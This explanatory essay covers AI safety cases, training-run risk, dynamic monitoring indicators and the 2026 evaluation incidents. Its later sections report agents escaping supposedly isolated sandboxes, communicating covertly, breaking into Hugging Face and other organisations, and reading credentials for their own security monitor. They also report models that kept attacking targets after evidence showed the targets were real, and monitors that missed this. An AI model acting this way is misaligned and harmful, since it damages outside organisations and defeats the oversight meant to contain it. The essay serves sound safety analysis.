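OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited access to "models with long-horizon capabilities", a wider category than the one model it had tested. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the restart. That record covers only this deployment, not OpenAI's other work, such as the evaluation from which its agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

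The episode still supports starting with a small deployment. Few people had access, somebody was monitoring the model, and OpenAI could stop it when it misbehaved. A full safety case written before the deployment would probably have missed these failures, because OpenAI's tests had missed them.

### Training as an operating context

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training as development. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply this idea to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

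OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

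In the other contexts, the system stays the same until somebody changes it, and a change is a reason to review the argument. Training is meant to change the model, so by Friday, test results from Monday describe an earlier version.

Suppose a run has ten stages, in each of which the model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks. At the start, the chance that it tries to break out of the sandbox is one in a million per attempt. If the chance stayed the same, the risk over the whole run would be about 1 per cent. If it doubled with each new stage, the risk of at least one attempt to break out would be

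> 1 − (1 − *p*₁)¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*₂)¹⁰⁰⁰ × … × (1 − *p*₁₀)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 64%

where *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ are the chances in each stage. About half of the expected attempts would come in the final stage, so a test at the beginning would reveal almost nothing about them.

The doubling is invented, but training could produce it. When a model takes a forbidden shortcut during reinforcement learning and gets a high score, training makes the shortcut more likely next time, whereas a customer's agent taking one leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI therefore wants developers to check training tasks for opportunities to cheat, and to adjust graders so that they penalise attempts to exploit them.

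A safety claim about a training run needs to state when the run must stop, as well as describe the model. OpenAI proposes limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and not letting the run continue if the model exceeds that limit. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the proposal also calls for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

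Training also differs from deployment because the developer builds the environment. The developer chooses the tasks, graders, tools and network connections, whereas a hospital has to take its wards and patients as they are. The developer can therefore describe the environment exactly and can remove a hazard altogether, for example by disconnecting the training computers from the live internet. In principle, the environment (E) should be easier to specify for training than for any other context.

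Building the environment also makes the developer responsible for its faults. A grader that rewards cheating is a hazard even if the sandbox is perfect, because the run then produces a model that cheats outside the sandbox. The safety argument therefore needs to claim both that the model does no harm during training and that training does not make it more dangerous afterwards. Strong isolation supports the first claim but is little evidence of how training changes the model's aims.

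As a model grows more capable during training, it may become able to escape a sandbox that contained earlier versions. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend using versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, subject to a safety analysis.

The developer also needs evidence before the largest run begins. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its biggest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Starting with smaller runs is sensible, but they can't show a behaviour that appears only in a more capable model.

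OpenAI would let the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a run, and would hold the managers in charge of the run accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and to technical staff, so that they are not all at one level of management. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right for training, because a failed attempt is evidence about what a later version of the model might manage to do.

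### Outside assessors and a threshold for training

By November 2026, OpenAI was training its leading models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff using a model for work can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. A model that behaved well during training may therefore have had no chance to take the actions that matter most in internal use. OpenAI requires a new review between training and internal use. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

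That month, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
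- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to some safety case documents.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's claim about internal use is unusually easy to refute, since one recorded attempt would be enough. The claim is about the past, so applying it to future deployments would require a further argument.

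The agreements are narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of this pledge and that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though he calls the choice of assessors good and would accept the agreements as a first step. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired similarly objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

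InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proposed a rule for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability level. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether the developer can still monitor the model. OpenAI left open who would enforce the rule.

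To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

> perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The measure suits pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's September guidelines do not cover that stage. A developer can calculate perplexity throughout a run, so the safety argument could expire when the model reaches a stated perplexity instead of on a date.

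OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity measures the model without its scaffold, but changing the scaffold alone greatly raised Astra's scores on the puzzle games. A developer's agents could therefore become much more capable without the model reaching the next perplexity level.

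## When the system or its context changes

A safety case describes a system and its operating context at the time of approval. Both can change afterwards while the document stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contrasts AI with aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification.

### Five ways a claim can expire

- A model update: the hospital's supplier replaces the model behind the letter tool, and the new version writes shorter letters that often leave out allergies.
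- Fine-tuning by a customer: a law firm trains a model further on its own files so that it writes like the firm's partners. The training also weakens some refusals, so the developer's test results no longer describe the firm's copy.
- A new tool or permission: RobotCorp lets its coding agent install software packages from the internet, so the robots' code may now include the work of strangers.
- A new group of users: the hospital opens the letter tool to patients, who are less likely than a doctor to spot a wrong dose.
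- Better ways of drawing out existing ability: a hobbyist publishes a scaffold with which a model solves hacking puzzles that it failed in the developer's tests.

The hobbyist's scaffold is the hardest of these to notice, because the weights, safeguards and users all stay the same. If the developer had claimed that the model couldn't solve such puzzles in any realistic set-up, the claim may have been false from the start. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for such gains in capability, but somebody has to keep measuring how much of the buffer is left.

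A time limit alone, such as the four-month forecast in Google DeepMind's Gemini case, can't deal with changes like these, because most of them don't happen on a fixed schedule.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for the most capable AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes their proposal as one in which developers link the claims in a case to live measurements of the system and revise the case semi-automatically when the measurements change. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on an argument about cyber capabilities.

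The measurements are safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that an indicator has a metric, a threshold and a link to a claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to respond. For a fleet of cars, the response might be to lower their speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take them all off the road.

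Under UL 4600, a company cannot rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. It also needs leading indicators, which count signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly.

An indicator that stays below its threshold doesn't prove that the claim is true, because the metric may miss some of the ways the claim can fail. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further monitors for the indicators themselves. One would report any loss that occurred without a warning from the indicators lower in the argument. They also raise the possibility that no set of indicators is sufficient for a complex system in an open world.

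In later work, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the measurements to revise the risk assessment behind a safety case. Its example is an aircraft that taxies by itself. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses them to raise confidence in a claim while no violations occur and to lower it promptly when one does. Herd and Heinemann tested the method in simulation on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

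Herd and Heinemann put a quick response ahead of exact Bayesian statistics, and a simple calculation shows why that might be wise. A common estimate of the chance of a violation in the next hour is

> (violations so far + 1) / (hours so far + 2)

After 10,000 hours without a violation, this gives about 0.01 per cent. One violation raises it only to about 0.02 per cent, even though the violation might mean that somebody recently changed the system and the earlier 10,000 hours no longer count.

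*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how likely a failure is. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (November 2026) describes work in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change. Most of these examples come from fields such as driving and aviation, where engineers know fairly well what to measure. There is much less evidence that the method works for a general-purpose model.

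### One assumption and its indicators

RobotCorp's safety case might assume that "the agent has no write access outside its project". The table lists indicators, thresholds and actions for this assumption, all invented for illustration.

| What RobotCorp measures | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Places outside the project where a test program with the agent's credentials can write, checked every hour and after each change of permissions | Any | Suspend the agent, remove the access and inspect everything it has written since the last clean check |
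| Blocked attempts by the agent to write outside the project | More than 2 in 1,000 sessions | Let the agent only propose changes until an engineer has found the cause |
| Files outside the project that the agent, or any agent it started, has changed | Any | Suspend the agent, restore the files and withdraw the safety claim |
| Forbidden writes that testers plant each day and the monitor fails to report | Any of 20 | Treat the monitor's other results as unreliable and suspend the agent |

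The test program and the blocked attempts can give a warning before harm occurs, but changed files show that the boundary has already failed. The planted writes check the monitor itself, as Ratiu and colleagues recommend.

RobotCorp tolerates a few blocked attempts because an agent may mistype a folder name. A rising number suggests that something in the agent's work gives it a reason to leave the project.

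An hourly check might be frequent enough for a human employee, but an agent that makes ten changes a minute could make 600 before the next check. The action therefore includes inspecting everything since the last clean check.

"Write access" also needs a definition. RobotCorp has to decide whether the agent has write access if it can start a second agent with wider permissions or leave a file in a shared store that other projects read. The table covers the second agent but not the shared store, and the test program tries only the places on its list, so the assumption could be false while every indicator reads zero.

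### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments where it trained the models involved. But agents in training began leaving one another messages on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

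OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the security team removed some of the agents' access after an outage, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading that response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was. By 8 July, the agents were online again.

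So OpenAI had something like an indicator, but an alert did not oblige anyone to stop the evaluation or re-examine the claim of isolation. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop. Under a rule introduced since then, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Most public information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

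In a statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the evaluation environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". But the safety of the evaluation depended on what the agents could obtain, including access the engineers had not provided.

### What Anthropic had assumed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the evaluation environments, had left an internet connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic had assumed that the environments had no connection.

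At OpenAI, the agents' own actions made the assumption false. Anthropic's assumption was already false when the runs began, so monitoring for changes would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Trying to open a web page from inside each environment before the runs began would have been far more informative.

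The false assumption also affected the models, because the prompts told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real companies because they believed this, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards the belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

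According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if its writers are wrong about the environment.

### Systems that can move their own boundary

A self-driving car leaves its operational design domain when it starts to rain, but the car cannot affect the rain. An agent can sometimes change its own permissions or what it can reach, and its task may give it a reason to. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

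An agent's tasks are therefore part of its operating context, whereas a car's destination usually isn't. A safety argument should state whether the agent can do its tasks within its permissions, and what it should do when it can't. Anthropic now advises testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before running it.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the instruments that monitor it. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Barrett and colleagues warn that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves lead to harm. If RobotCorp's agent could edit the test program or its logs, RobotCorp could not rely on the zeros in the first row of the table.

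An indicator shouldn't depend on the agent's description of itself either. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A record of network connections isn't affected by the model's reasoning in this way.

The car's fallback doesn't transfer well to agents. When rain takes a car outside its domain, the car can usually be trusted to slow down and pull over, because the rain doesn't affect whether it follows its instruction to stop. An agent that has widened its own access has already put its task ahead of its limits. One of Anthropic's research models did stop an attack after identifying its target as real. But when researchers re-ran the episode from various points, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic concedes that the original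 outcome may have been lucky. The safety argument should therefore rely on something outside the agent to stop it, such as software that cuts its connection.

### Isolation as a claim with its own evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* treats a statement such as "the environment has no internet access" as a claim, which the author of a safety case has to support by inspecting the mechanism that enforces it or testing that mechanism against an adversary. An author who recorded the statement as an assumption could leave it without evidence.

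The events of 2026 support treating isolation as a claim that needs evidence. Both companies ran their evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Safety therefore depended on isolation. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment and had no process for verifying that configuration.

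However, evidence for isolation might not have been enough at OpenAI. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Any evidence for isolation rests on further assumptions about the underlying software, and the author of a safety argument has to accept some of them without evidence.

Tests also have a statistical limit. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts the chance of escape below about 1 per cent per attempt. A programme of 10,000 runs could still produce 100 escapes. The developer would need a second barrier and fast detection as well, and could then make a more modest claim that the evidence can support:

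> No model at least as capable as this one escaped in 300 supervised attempts. If one does escape, a monitor it cannot reach cuts the connection within a minute.

Some evaluations can't be isolated. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, the claim has to be that somebody can detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets.

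Demanding this much evidence everywhere would be excessive. The hospital's letter tool can't call other tools or open a network connection, so an assumption with a routine check is probably enough. The case for a separate claim is strongest when the system could plausibly change the condition itself, or when the developer has removed other safeguards because of that condition. RobotCorp's agent meets the first criterion, and the July evaluations met both.

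Evidence that a sandbox isolates a model can also become outdated, since a sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to first have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
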